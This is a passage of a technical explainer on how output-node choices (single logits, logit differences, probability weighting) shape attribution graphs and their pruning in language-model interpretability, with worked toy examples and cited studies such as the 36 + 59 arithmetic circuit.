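Their method, ALTI-Logit, gives each word of the prompt a share of the logit difference. At each layer, it calculates how much each position's vector adds to each logit through the attention heads. Each vector already mixes information from several words, so the method also estimates each word's proportion. In their example, two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The word "upon" makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, so it gets 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6. The contrastive score is again the word's total for one token minus its total for the other. The proportions are the same for both tokens, just as the edges between features in an attribution graph do not depend on the output node.

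The test case was verb agreement, such as the choice between "has" and "have" in a sentence whose subject is "report". ALTI-Logit attributed the choice to "report", while the gradient and erasure methods attributed it to other words, which differed between methods. ALTI-Logit also matched the grammatical evidence better than those methods across several models and datasets. All the methods compared were contrastive, so the result supports decomposing logits more than it supports contrast.

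Another problem with this kind of test is that an explanation scores well for identifying the word a grammarian would choose, even though the model might get the verb right for some other reason. Yin and Neubig's work on BLiMP has the same problem. Ferrando and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that the models rely on the right word. When the wrong verb form got the higher probability, the grammatical evidence had typically added less to the logit difference. They did not intervene on the model to check this, and they recommend using the method alongside other debugging tools.

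### Wrong answers against right ones

Someone asking why a model made a mistake usually wants to compare the wrong token with the correct one. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to study errors that small Qwen3 models made on four benchmarks, covering instruction-following, mathematics, coding and tasks for AI agents. For each error, it attributes the logit of the wrong token minus the logit of a correct one. Anything with a positive score therefore pushed the model towards its mistake, and anything with a negative score favoured the correct token.

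Tan and colleagues took the wrong token to be the earliest one at which the response went off course. Four language models proposed candidates, and people checked them. The correct token was the studied model's highest-ranked alternative that would put the response back on course. If none of its top ten tokens would, they looked at the top ten of a larger model, and if that also failed, they chose a token by hand. They also required the wrong token's logit to exceed the correct token's by more than 1, which makes the wrong token at least 2.7 times as likely.

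This procedure gave a usable pair for only 17% to 41% of failures, depending on the benchmark. On three of the four benchmarks, the most common obstacle was the lack of a valid correct token, which ruled out about two-thirds of the failures in instruction-following and in agent tasks. Many real mistakes apparently have no single token that would have fixed them.

In one of the usable pairs, the user asks for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without any commas, and Qwen3-0.6B writes a comma where "and" would have been fine. The instruction about commas should have a clearly negative score, because it is a reason to write "and". It does in the 4-billion-parameter model but not in the 0.6-billion-parameter model. Tan and colleagues describe this pattern, in which a relevant word gets too little weight, as the most common one on all four benchmarks.

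Their method uses AttnLRP, unlike the one behind transcoder graphs, and passes the logit difference backwards through the model by special rules for each kind of component. The nodes of their attribution graphs are whole hidden states, one for each layer and position, instead of features. In the authors' judgment, scores for the prompt's words were enough to show a recognisable pattern in most instruction, coding and agent failures, but many mathematical errors remained unexplained even with the graph. In one, the model had written that 1.0175 to the power of 20 was about 1.4 and continued with "0" when the next digit should have been "1". The contrast between "0" and "1" was clear, but hidden states were too coarse to show how the model had done the arithmetic.

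### Basketball and football in a real graph

The invented features S, J and K have rough counterparts in the graph that Ameisen and colleagues built for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". 18L predicts "basketball" with 65% probability. Two main paths lead to the output. One runs from "plays" and "sport" through features for sport and for saying a sport, and raises the logits of basketball, football and other sports. The other runs from features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities to features related to basketball, which have positive edges to the basketball logit and negative edges to the football logit.

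The graph can show both effects because Ameisen and colleagues included several sports among the outputs. If the only output were the basketball logit, the sport features and the basketball features would both appear as causes of "basketball", with nothing to distinguish their roles. If the target were the basketball logit minus the football logit, any equal contribution the sport features make to both sports would cancel. The basketball features would have stronger edges to the target, because lowering the football logit increases the difference. For example, a hypothetical feature with an edge of +1.0 to basketball and −0.4 to football would have an edge of +1.4 to the difference.

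The interventions on this prompt are consistent with two paths. Suppressing either the sport features or the Michael Jordan features had a large effect on the basketball logit and a smaller effect on the other group of features. This confirms that both groups affect the basketball logit, but testing their roles in favoring basketball over football would require measuring the football logit too. If the sport features raise both logits about equally, suppressing them should leave the ratio of the basketball and football probabilities roughly unchanged. Suppressing the Michael Jordan features should bring the two probabilities much closer together.

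### The case for contrast

The argument for using a logit difference is that people who ask about a prediction usually have an alternative in mind, and the difference measures the model's preference between the two tokens. Causes that favour both tokens equally don't affect that preference, so leaving them out makes for a better explanation.

Someone investigating an error nearly always has an alternative token in mind. Someone who wants to know how a model came to write an acronym is less likely to, because no other string of letters particularly interests them. No graph can explain why a random draw produced one token rather than another. Chat software often draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, so Gemma-2 2B would sometimes write "Texas" in the example about Dallas, even though the logit for "Texas" is 2.4 lower than the logit for "Austin". A graph with this logit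 difference as its target would explain why "Texas" was less likely, but not why the random draw produced it on that occasion.

The claim about measurement is the strongest of the four because it follows directly from the softmax formula for any two tokens. However, it covers only one pair of tokens at one step. Many answers take several tokens, and a model may go wrong gradually, without any one token being decisive. Tan and colleagues suggest contrasting phrases or reasoning steps for such cases.

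A feature that adds the same amount to both logits doesn't change the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. If the feature also affects the contrast by a longer route, perhaps by activating a basketball feature, the graph will still show that route. But a feature that doesn't affect the preference may be necessary for the question to make sense. If S were missing from the invented example, the logits of basketball and football would fall to 3 and −1, and the gap between them would still be 4. Football would then be less likely than "the", so few people would ask why it lost to basketball.

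The evidence that contrast gives better explanations is weaker. It comes mostly from Yin and Neubig's work on saliency maps, where the improvement for users was small. Tan and colleagues used contrast throughout, so we cannot tell from their results what it added. None of these studies compared a transcoder graph for a logit difference with one for a single logit on the same prompt. Contrast also has not become the norm for attribution graphs. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), which uses the score of a concept detector as its target, still describes a single next-token logit as the standard choice.

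### Choosing the competitor

One objection is that the analyst's choice of competitor determines the answer. An analyst could make S look important by comparing basketball with "the", or K by comparing it with football. Both graphs would be correct, but a reader who saw only one would not know what the other contained.

One safeguard is to report the competitor's probability. A graph explaining why a one-in-a-million token lost is about something the model was never likely to do. Always using the most likely competitor would prevent favouritism, but it would not always give a useful comparison. In the Dallas example, the runner-up to "Austin" is "not", at 7.7%. Comparing the two would mostly explain why the model gave an answer straight after "is" instead of starting a negative statement. "Texas" is less likely than "not", but it is the right competitor for finding out why the model named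 the capital instead of the state. "Fort", presumably the beginning of "Fort Worth", would be better for finding out why it named one Texan city over another. So the analyst should also say which question the competitor was chosen to answer.

Another safeguard is to compare the token with several competitors. This takes little extra computation, because the edges to each token's logit are enough to calculate every pairwise difference. The difference for basketball minus "the" is the sum of the differences for basketball minus football and football minus "the". K raises basketball by 2 relative to football and lowers football by 2 relative to "the", so it leaves basketball's lead over "the" unchanged.

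There is some evidence that similar competitors give similar explanations. Tan and colleagues took 12 of their failure cases and tried three other correct tokens for each. On average, about 7.5 of the ten words that contributed most to the error stayed the same. However, the sample is small, and all the alternatives were plausible replacements for the same wrong token.

Yin and Neubig compared common words with 10,000 possible competitors and grouped the competitors that produced similar saliency maps. When the explained word was "he", one group consisted of female pronouns such as "she", "her" and "hers". For "black", one group contained mostly colours and another contained words like "Asian", "Chinese" and "English". Replacing "white" with "red" as the competitor would probably change the saliency map for "black" very little, while replacing it with "Chinese" could change the map a lot.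 An analyst with limited time would do better to take one competitor from each group than several from the same one.

### Raised winner or lowered rival

A single number for the difference also hides how a feature produced it. J and K both get 2 in the comparison with football, although J raises basketball and K lowers football. S gets 0 because it raises both sports by 3, but a feature that affected neither would also get 0. Reporting the basketball and football attributions alongside their difference would distinguish these cases. J would appear as 2 and 0, K as 0 and −2, and S as 3 and 3, so S would remain visible as a shared cause.

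Removing the direct effect of either feature, J or K, cuts the ratio of basketball's probability to football's from about 55 to about 7, but the two removals affect other tokens differently. Removing J's effect makes basketball less likely relative to every other token, so the probability of "the" rises from 0.7% to 4.2%. Removing K's effect makes football more likely relative to every other token, so the probability of "the" falls slightly, to 0.6%.

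When both attributions are reported, shifts that change no probability affect the results again, whereas the subtraction had cancelled them. If K also raised every logit by 2, its raw attributions would be 2 and 0, the same as J's, even though its effect on the probabilities would be unchanged. Centring both attributions prevents this. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, K's centred attributions are almost exactly 0 and −2 with or without the extra shift. "Raised" and "lowered" then mean that the logit moved up or down relative to the average token.

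Some ways of lowering a competitor's logit do not show up in either number. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that attribution in general does not handle inhibition well. One reason may be that their graphs include nodes only for active features. Suppose a Michael Jordan feature pushes a "say football" feature below its threshold. The football feature then has an activation of zero, so it has no node and no edge to any logit. The football logit is lower than it would have been, but the graph does not attribute that reduction to the Michael Jordan feature, whichever competitor the analyst chose. One way to detect the effect is to switch off the Michael Jordan feature in the model and see whether the football feature becomes active.

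## Several output nodes in one graph

An attribution graph can also have separate output nodes for "basketball" and "football", each with its own edges. The reader can work out the logit difference by subtraction, but the graph does not show the result. For example, S has an edge of +3 to each node, and the reader has to notice that the two cancel.

With four features and two tokens, this is quick. For a feature several steps back, the reader would have to follow every path to each token, keep track of the signs, and subtract one total from the other. Ameisen and colleagues report that even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, far too many to trace by eye. Readers therefore rely on the pruning algorithm to select the nodes worth looking at, but it does not subtract one token's total from the other's either.

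### How the pruning algorithm works

The algorithm starts from a matrix A of edge weights. Each row stands for a node that receives edges, and each column for a node that sends them. The steps are:

1. Replace every edge weight with its absolute value.
2. Divide each row by its total, so that the inputs to each node sum to 1. Each entry of A is now the source's share of the target's input.
3. Add up the paths of every length: B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix.
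4. Average the rows of B that belong to the output nodes, weighting each by its token's probability. This gives every node s an influence of Σ_t p_t B(t, s), where t runs over the output nodes.
5. Sort the nodes by influence and keep the highest until they hold about 80% of the total.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 4 on the nodes that remain. Score each edge by multiplying its share by the influence of the node it leads to, and keep the highest-scoring edges until they hold about 98% of the total.

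Output nodes have no outgoing edges, so they have no influence of their own. For edges into them, step 6 uses the token's probability instead.

As an example of step 3, suppose a feature C, for basketball players, supplies 60% of the input to J, and J supplies a third of the input to the basketball node. The path from C through J has a strength of 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2 and is one of the terms in A². Longer paths appear in higher powers of A. The series ends because edges run only from earlier layers to later ones, so no path can loop.

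Influence can also be pictured as a random walk. The walk starts at an output node, chosen at random in proportion to the tokens' probabilities. At each step, it moves back to a source node with probability equal to that source's share. It stops when it reaches a prompt token or an error node. A node's influence is proportional to the probability that the walk passes through it.

(The published pseudocode for step 4 multiplies B by the probabilities without transposing it first. Taken literally, this gives every node a score of zero, because nothing leads out of an output node. The description in the text of the paper, a weighted average of rows, is the one to follow.)

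The 80% in step 5 is a share of the summed influence of all nodes, not of the logit. If three features form a chain that carries all the influence to the output, each has an influence of 1 and the total is 3, so the sum counts the same path three times. Ameisen and colleagues say they chose the thresholds by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read, and that the thresholds correspond only very roughly to a percentage of influence lost. The default settings usually keep about one edge in 500.

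They also give figures at several thresholds for another acronym prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG". Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph accounts for.

| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

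Raising the threshold from 80% to 95% more than quadruples the number of nodes. Each of the many nodes that the default threshold removes has little influence, so whether a feature stays in the graph depends heavily on how the algorithm weights the outputs.

### The cost of being unlikely

In the invented Michael Jordan example, "basketball" has a probability of 97.6%, so it is the only output node under the 95% rule. Feature K lowers the football logit by 2 but has no edge to the basketball node, so its influence is zero unless it also affects other features.

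Suppose the analyst adds a node for "football" by hand. The edges into it are +3 from S, −2 from K and +1 from G. By absolute size, K supplies a third of the input to "football", the same share that J supplies to "basketball". The algorithm then multiplies J's share by 0.976 and K's by 0.018. The last column of the table below gives the KL divergence from the original probabilities to those after removing the feature's direct contribution.

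| Feature | Influence, basketball only | Influence, basketball and football | Influence, difference node | KL divergence on removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, "say a sport" | 0.488 | 0.497 | 0 | 0.098 |
| J, "Michael Jordan" | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.5 | 0.096 |
| K, "not football" | 0 | 0.006 | 0.5 | 0.072 |
| G, "any word" | 0.163 | 0.166 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the football node hardly changes anything. K still comes last by a wide margin, and the 80% threshold prunes it. Yet removing K would change the model's output about three-quarters as much as removing J, while removing G, which ranks well above K, would change nothing. A single output node for the difference between the logits gives J and K half the influence each but leaves out S, which matters as much as J to the distribution as a whole.

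J has about 55 times as much influence as K. This equals the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities because J and K supply equal shares of the input to their respective output nodes. In a real graph with hundreds of nodes, K's influence of 0.006 might be enough to survive pruning, but K would still rank far below an equally strong feature that acted on the likelier token.

If the weights changed but the edges stayed the same, K would overtake G only once "football" had more than half of the two tokens' combined probability, and by then the model would be predicting "football". Centring the logits removes G from the graph but barely increases K's influence. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, K's share of the football node rises from a third to two-fifths, and its influence rises from 0.006 to 0.007.

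Keeping or dropping the node that crosses the 80% threshold makes a difference in a graph this small, though it hardly matters in one with hundreds of nodes. S holds half of the total influence, and J brings the sum to 83%. The pseudocode drops the node that crosses the threshold, so only S would remain. The documentation for the library by Hanna and colleagues describes keeping nodes whose cumulative influence is at or above the threshold, which presumably means keeping the one that crosses it, in this case J.

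Edge pruning has the same bias towards likely tokens. The scores of all the edges into a node add up to the node's score, so the edges into "football" total only 0.018. Suppose S and J survive the first cut and nothing leads into them. The edges from S and J to "basketball" then account for 98.2% of the total, so the algorithm discards the edge from S to "football". S now looks like a feature that supports only "basketball", and the football node that the analyst added has no edges left. A real graph contains thousands of weaker edges, so a strong edge to an unlikely token has a better chance of surviving, but the token's low probability still reduces the edge's score.

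### Successful suppression hides itself

K ranks low partly because of its own effect on the prediction. Without K, the football logit would be 4 instead of 2, and "football" would have a probability of 11.8%. In the table below, K lowers the football logit by different amounts while the other features stay unchanged.

| K lowers the football logit by | P(basketball) | P(football) | Football node by default? | Influence of K |
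|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.6% | 11.8% | Yes | 0 |
| 0.5 | 91.8% | 7.5% | Yes | 0.008 |
| 1 | 94.7% | 4.7% | Yes | 0.009 |
| 2 | 97.6% | 1.8% | No | 0.006 if added by hand |
| 4 | 99.1% | 0.2% | No | 0.001 if added by hand |

Once K lowers the football logit by about 1.1, the probability of "basketball" passes 95% and the graph no longer includes a node for "football". Even if the analyst adds that node by hand, K's influence peaks at a reduction of about 0.9 and then falls. It falls because K's share of the football node is multiplied by the probability of "football", which shrinks faster than the share grows.

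The same holds for any feature that suppresses a competing token. If the feature lowers the token's probability enough, the token drops off the list of output nodes, and the graph omits the edge that would have shown the suppression. A graph built with the default rule can therefore show weak or partial suppression but leave out suppression strong enough to decide the output. The absence of negative edges is not evidence that the model had no competing token to suppress.

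The effect is smaller when the model is unsure. In the real graph for the Michael Jordan prompt, 18L gave "basketball" a probability of only 65%, so other sports were also among the outputs, and the graph showed basketball features lowering the football logit. A more confident model might suppress football more strongly without its graph showing the suppression.

Features have a similar problem, since the graph includes only active ones. Ameisen and colleagues describe a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku in which features for familiar names switch off a set of "can't answer" features. They found the "can't answer" features by comparing prompts about known people with prompts about an invented person, "Michael Batkin", and focusing on features that were active on at least one prompt of each pair.

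An analyst could look for suppressed tokens in the same way. Replacing "Michael Jordan" with an unfamiliar name would show which sports the model assigns probability to when the name doesn't favor basketball, and those tokens could then get output nodes in the original graph. Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for inactive features that would become active if a single other feature were ablated. An analyst could likewise ablate features one at a time and note which tokens gain probability. Removing K, for example, would raise "football" from 1.8% to 11.8% and so identify it as a suppressed token. Both searches require extra runs of the model, and the first also requires a sensible comparison prompt.

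### Helping and hindering look alike

The algorithm begins by taking absolute values, so a feature that raises both tokens can score the same as one that raises the first and lowers the second. Suppose one feature adds 2 to both the basketball and football logits, while another adds 2 to basketball and subtracts 2 from football. In absolute value, they contribute equally to each node, so their influence is identical whatever the probabilities. But their edges to the logit difference (basketball minus football) are 0 and +4, respectively.

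The interactive display still shows the signs on the edges, so a reader who inspects both features can tell them apart. The difference is not visible in the ranking or in any summary based on influence, such as a list of the ten most important features.

The loss matters more for features further back. Let C supply 60% of the input to J and 90% of the input to K, all of it positive. C raises basketball through J and lowers football through K, so both paths favour basketball over football. If C instead inhibited J, the path through J would work against basketball, but the algorithm would still give C the same score.

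The target still affects C's influence. With separate nodes for the two tokens, C's influence is 0.6 × 0.325 + 0.9 × 0.006, or about 0.20, nearly all of it through J. With a difference node, it is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.75. Changing the output nodes has brought C's route through K into the graph, even though the edges into J and K are the same in both.

Ameisen and colleagues mention setting all negative edges to zero instead of taking absolute values. The score would then measure support. But the alternative is worse for studying competition between tokens, because K has no positive edges to an output, so its influence would be zero even if "football" had a node and a high probability.

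One reason to take absolute values is that positive and negative paths could otherwise cancel. A feature with two large opposite effects might then score zero and be dropped from the graph, even though ablating it could disturb many later features. An unsigned score keeps such a feature and leaves the reader to interpret the signs.

There is evidence that unsigned influence predicts the size of real effects. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured the relative change in the activations of later features. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the absolute value of this change. They used the absolute value because influence has no sign, so the correlation does not show whether the graph gets the direction of an effect right.

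### Which features the program explores

On long prompts, the choice of output nodes can affect which features the program explores, before any pruning. The program must run a separate backward pass to find each feature's inputs, and the number of active features grows with the length of the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues therefore sometimes build the graph adaptively. They start with the edges into the output nodes, estimate which features have the most influence, compute the inputs of those features, and update the estimates. They repeat this until they have explored a set number of nodes. Until the program explores a feature, that feature has no incoming edges, so the calculation treats it as an error node.

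The library by Hanna and colleagues can also limit the number of features it explores, and its documentation gives a default maximum of 7,500. At about a hundred active features per token, a 75-token prompt would reach that limit, but the number of active features depends on the transcoder. The largest cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku averages 235 active features per token, so a 32-token prompt would reach the limit.

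Under such a limit, the output nodes determine which parts of the model's computation the program examines. If the only output is "basketball", features that matter only because they activate K go to the back of the queue, and the program may never compute what activated them. K would be near the front with a difference node, but with separate nodes weighted by probability, it would again come after features with tiny effects on "basketball".

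Lowering the pruning threshold can bring back a pruned node, because the program has already computed the node's edges, but it can't supply the inputs of a feature that the program never explored. To get those inputs, the analyst has to run the attribution again with different outputs or a higher limit on the number of features explored. On a short prompt, where the program explores every active feature, adding an output node later requires only one more backward pass, from the new node.

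### What the quality scores measure

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to judge how much of the computation a graph explains. The replacement score is the fraction of paths to the outputs, weighted by strength, that start at the prompt's tokens rather than at error nodes. It equals the chance that the random walk ends at a prompt token. The completeness score is based on individual edges. It is the average share of each node's input that comes from features and tokens rather than errors, with nodes weighted by their influence.

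Completeness is more lenient than the replacement score, because a path that passes through several well-explained features before reaching an error gets partial credit. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which 18L continues with "telephone", a graph built with the cross-layer transcoder has a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With per-layer transcoders, completeness is almost the same, at 0.78, but the replacement score is only 0.37.

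Both scores depend on influence, so they weight the outputs the same way pruning does. Suppose error nodes supply 10% of the input to "basketball" and 60% of the input to "football", and every feature traces back entirely to the prompt. The replacement score for "basketball" alone is 0.90. Adding "football" lowers it only to 0.89, although the score for "football" alone would be 0.40. A high score for a graph with several outputs therefore doesn't mean that the graph explains each of them well. To check that, the analyst has to score each output separately.

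A difference node can score higher or lower than either of its tokens. If an error node adds the same amount to both logits, its effect cancels in the difference, and the score improves. If the errors push the two logits in opposite directions while most of the known features push them in the same direction, the features cancel and the errors dominate. The difference would then score low even if both tokens scored high, which would mean that the transcoder accounts for the tokens' logits but not for the model's preference between them.

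The scores also don't measure whether the analyst has chosen the right outputs. A graph for "basketball" could have a perfect replacement score without containing K, because K has no effect on the basketball logit. The scores for a pruned graph count pruned nodes as errors, but removing a feature with no influence on the chosen outputs doesn't lower them.

### Competition in published graphs

An informal network-motif analysis from 2026 gives some idea of how competition appears in existing graphs. Motif analysis, a method from systems biology, counts small wiring patterns in a network and compares the counts with those in randomly rewired versions. The 2026 analysis covered 99 attribution graphs from Neuronpedia, each with 24 to 433 nodes. In every graph, the feedforward loop, in which one node affects another both directly and through a third, was more common than in the rewired versions.

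Its author then examined the strongest loops in a graph for the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In one, a "say a capital" feature raises later features for the same general idea but has a negative direct edge to the last of them. Another has only positive edges and runs from the general idea of a capital to features for saying "Austin". The author interprets this as output competition, in which the generic answer loses to the specific one.

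In a graph for a request to make a bomb, the model begins its refusal with "I" at a probability of 0.9998. A feature for complex or controversial topics has a negative edge to that token's logit, but several refusal features outweigh it. Under the 95% rule, "I" is the only token with an output node. The graph can therefore show that the feature lowered the logit for "I", but not which token it made more likely.

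Both examples are suggestive, but the 99 graphs provide little evidence of how common such competition is. The motif counts ignore the sign of each edge, so a feedforward loop that supports an answer counts the same as one that suppresses it. The evidence for competition comes from feature labels and edge weights in two graphs, with no interventions to confirm them. The graphs had also been pruned, which may have removed features that acted only on unlikely tokens.

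### When extra nodes are worth having

Extra output nodes add almost no computing time, since ten of them fit in one batch of 256 backward passes, the default batch size in the package documentation. The main drawback is that the reader has more edges to follow and more features to interpret, some of which may have nothing to do with the question.

How much the extra output nodes enlarge the graph depends on the model's confidence. In the "Austin" example, between about a third and a half of the weight goes to other tokens, such as "not" and "the". The graph therefore includes features that explain only why the model might have continued with "the", although most readers would open it to learn about "Austin". When the model is confident, probability weighting reduces this clutter by pruning such features, but they are also the ones that would explain why the other tokens were less likely.

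The default is a reasonable choice for someone who has no particular question yet, because it shows the likely tokens and their main causes without requiring a decision about which alternatives matter. For a question about two specific tokens, a difference node is better because the pruning and any adaptive construction then focus on that comparison.

Giving separate output nodes equal weights is a compromise between the difference node and the default. It keeps S as a shared cause, which the difference node does not, without lowering K's influence for having made "football" unlikely, as the default does. With centred logits, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and equal weights for "basketball" and "football", the influence is 0.6 for S, 0.2 each for J and K, and zero for G. The library by Hanna and colleagues returns the matrix of direct effects before pruning, so an analyst can recalculate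 influence with other weights without tracing the whole graph again.

Equal weights work only for a few deliberately chosen tokens. With ten equally weighted outputs, nine-tenths of the weight would go to explaining tokens other than the model's prediction, and a token with a one-in-a-million probability would count as much as the predicted one.

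## How the choice changes the role a feature seems to play

After pruning, someone still has to describe what each remaining feature does. People use labels such as "say a sport" for three different properties. One of them depends on which output nodes the graph has, so it isn't fixed the way a feature's layer is.

### Three meanings of a feature's role

The first property is what the feature responds to, meaning the texts in which its activation is above zero. The choice of output nodes does not affect this.

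The second is which tokens the feature promotes in general. Let D be the sum of the feature's decoder vectors. Each unit of activation adds u_w · D to the logit of token w, up to a normalisation factor that is the same for all tokens. Ranking tokens by u_w · D therefore gives the same order on every prompt, and feature displays usually show the tokens at the top and bottom.

The third is what the feature contributes to the candidate tokens on this prompt. Its edges to the output nodes give the direct part of that contribution, including any routes through attention heads. A feature on an earlier token can reach the output only through attention heads, so its list of promoted tokens may not predict its edges well.

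Ameisen and colleagues label features using the first two properties and the features' connections. They name a "digital" feature after the word it responds to. A "say DAG" feature is active on several tokens, but the text "dag" follows in each example, and "dag" is also the token it promotes most. Features in the middle layers are harder to label. One of them is active at the start of acronyms whose second letter is D, but only some of the tokens it promotes have D as their second letter. Ameisen and colleagues do not expect a perfect match, because such a feature also acts through later features. They find the lists of promoted tokens less interpretable the further a feature is from the last layer.

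Features that share a label can respond to different things. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none; each "say 'during'" feature was active on only some of the prompts.

### Five features with the same edge

The third property is the one a single output node can misrepresent. An example is the sum 36 + 59, which Ameisen and colleagues studied in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The features below are simplified and all the numbers are invented. Each entry is the amount a feature adds to a token's logit.

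| Feature | 85 | 94 | 95 | 96 | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "any word" | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| "say a number" | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| "sum ends in 5" | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| "sum near 92" | 0.5 | 2.1 | 2 | 1.9 | 0 |
| "sum is 95" | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| "not 96" | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

If the only output node is the raw logit of 95, the first five features all have an edge of +2 and the sixth has none. One of the five raises every logit, one promotes a category, two narrow the category down, and one picks the answer, but their final edges are identical. Centring the logit would distinguish the "any word" feature, but the other four would still look alike.

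Comparing 95 with 85 gives "sum near 92" a credit of 1.5 and "sum ends in 5" a credit of zero, because 85 also ends in 5. Comparing 95 with 94 instead gives "sum ends in 5" a credit of 2 and "sum near 92" a credit of −0.1, because 94 is slightly closer to 92. So "sum near 92" supports 95 in the single-output graph but counts very slightly against it in a comparison with 94.

The choice of candidates matters more than their number. With 94, 95 and 96 as outputs, the features "sum ends in 5" and "sum is 95" have identical edges. Adding 85 distinguishes the two features. To decide between two descriptions of a feature, the analyst needs a token that fits only one of them. For example, 85 fits "ends in 5" but not "near 92", and 94 fits only "near 92".

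A single edge can be misleading about a feature's role. In the published Michael Jordan graph, the feature that Ameisen and colleagues label "discussing basketball" has an edge of −0.012 to the basketball logit. Taken alone, that edge makes the feature seem to hinder the answer. But its edges to the other sports are all more negative, including −0.045 for football, −0.041 for hockey and −0.038 for baseball. The display seems to give each edge as a share of the receiving node's total input, so these numbers are not on exactly the same scale. Even so, the feature lowers football more than basketball unless the basketball node's total input is nearly four times the football node's. Its direct effect is probably to rule out other sports.

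### Inside 36 + 59

Arithmetic is a good place to study these roles because there are few enough inputs to check them all. Ameisen and colleagues recorded each feature's activation on all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", with a and b from 0 to 99, and plotted it on a grid. A diagonal stripe means the feature responds to a particular sum, and a regular pattern of dots means it responds to particular last digits. They also plotted how strongly features promote each number token.

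For 36 + 59, the graph has three main paths. One computes the last digit, one carries a moderately precise estimate of the sum, and one carries a rough estimate. Features such as "sum ends in 5" and "sum near 92" combine these results, and later features represent sums ending in 95. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last few layers.

On the last-digit path, the model first needs a feature for the pair of digits, here a 6 and a 9. Ameisen and colleagues call it a lookup table feature and write it as "_6 + _9", where the underscore stands for any tens digit. A feature that read the two numbers directly could not recognise a sum in one step, because its preactivation would be a number depending on a plus a number depending on b. Write this as g(a) + h(b). Then

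[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)]

because both sides contain the same four terms. Measure the preactivation from the feature's threshold. If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one bracket on the right must be positive too. The feature would then also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which do not add up to 5. The model gets round this by detecting digit pairs first and combining them afterwards. "Sum ends in 5" features receive input from "_6 + _9", "_7 + _8" and similar pairs.

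The "_6 + _9" feature also directly promotes numbers ending in 5, so its promoted tokens look the same as those of the "sum ends in 5" feature. Adding 85, 94 and 96 as outputs would not help distinguish the two features, because they differ only in what they respond to.

### What happened when the authors suppressed each part

Ameisen and colleagues then suppressed groups of features in Haiku by reversing the sign of their activations rather than setting them to zero. When they suppressed the features for a last digit of 6, the rest of the last-digit path weakened, but the features for the approximate size of the sum, including "sum near 92", stayed mostly intact. The model confidently answered 98. When they suppressed the features for a last digit of 9, it answered 91.

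Both wrong answers are in the nineties, as one would expect if the model kept the size of the sum and lost only the last digit. Suppressing the features for "about 30" and "about 59" instead weakened the estimates of size and did not affect the last-digit path.

Recording only the logit of 95 would have missed most of this. That logit presumably fell in both last-digit experiments, as one would expect after suppressing any feature that supports 95. The replacement tokens, 98 and 91, showed which part of the calculation was still intact.

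The exact digits are harder to explain. Ameisen and colleagues point out that 98 ends in the same digit as 9 + 9, as though the model had added the remaining 9 to itself. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should have produced 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but it produced 91. They advise readers not to make much of this arithmetic.

Suppressing the "_6 + _9" lookup features spread the answer over a range of about 5, and suppressing the final features for sums ending in 95 spread it over a wider band. A plausible explanation is that, without a last digit, the model has only an estimate of the sum, accurate to within a few units. But the experiment complicates this explanation because it reversed the features' sign. A reversed "_6 + _9" feature lowers the numbers it had been raising, so the experiment pushed the model away from 95 as well as removing support for it.

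The researchers also admit that they made numerous mistakes when they labelled these features from example texts alone. They mistook a "_6 + _9" feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature because of the numbers that came after it in the examples. They also struggled to distinguish rough features of different scales, and to tell whether a feature responded to only a few inputs or whether those inputs were just common in the data. The grids corrected these errors, but making a grid requires listing every relevant input, which nobody can do for refusals or celebrities.

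### Tokens that were never in the running

More output tokens are not always better, because most features affect some logits in ways that never matter. For example, the "say 15" feature also promotes "duty". Someone who assumed that every promoted token was meaningful might look for a connection between "duty" and the number 15, or decide that the feature has two meanings. Such implausible tokens should be left out of a feature's label, much as they are left out of a log-odds target.

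*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes how such connections can arise. A model has far more features and tokens than its residual stream has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. Suppose there are 1,000 dimensions and 100,000 tokens. If the unembedding vectors pointed in random directions, a feature's decoder vector would have a cosine of about ±0.03 with a typical unembedding vector and about 0.13 with the closest one. A feature that is only moderately aligned with its real targets could easily have some tokens in its top ten by chance.

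Olah and colleagues use the term interference weights for connections that exist only because of this crowding. They say these weights make the model's predictions worse or at least do not improve them. They cannot remove interference weights just by discarding small weights, because the real and interference weights overlapped in size in an earlier study of a feature for base64 text (data encoded as letters and digits). They ask readers to treat all the claims in their informal note with low confidence.

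A later note from the same line of work, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describes an example from a trained one-layer transformer. The model completes "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" is to the token "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse.

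The note ranks weights by how much they change the output probabilities. If a weight adds a_w to the logit of each token w, its effectiveness is

½ · average of Var_p(a)

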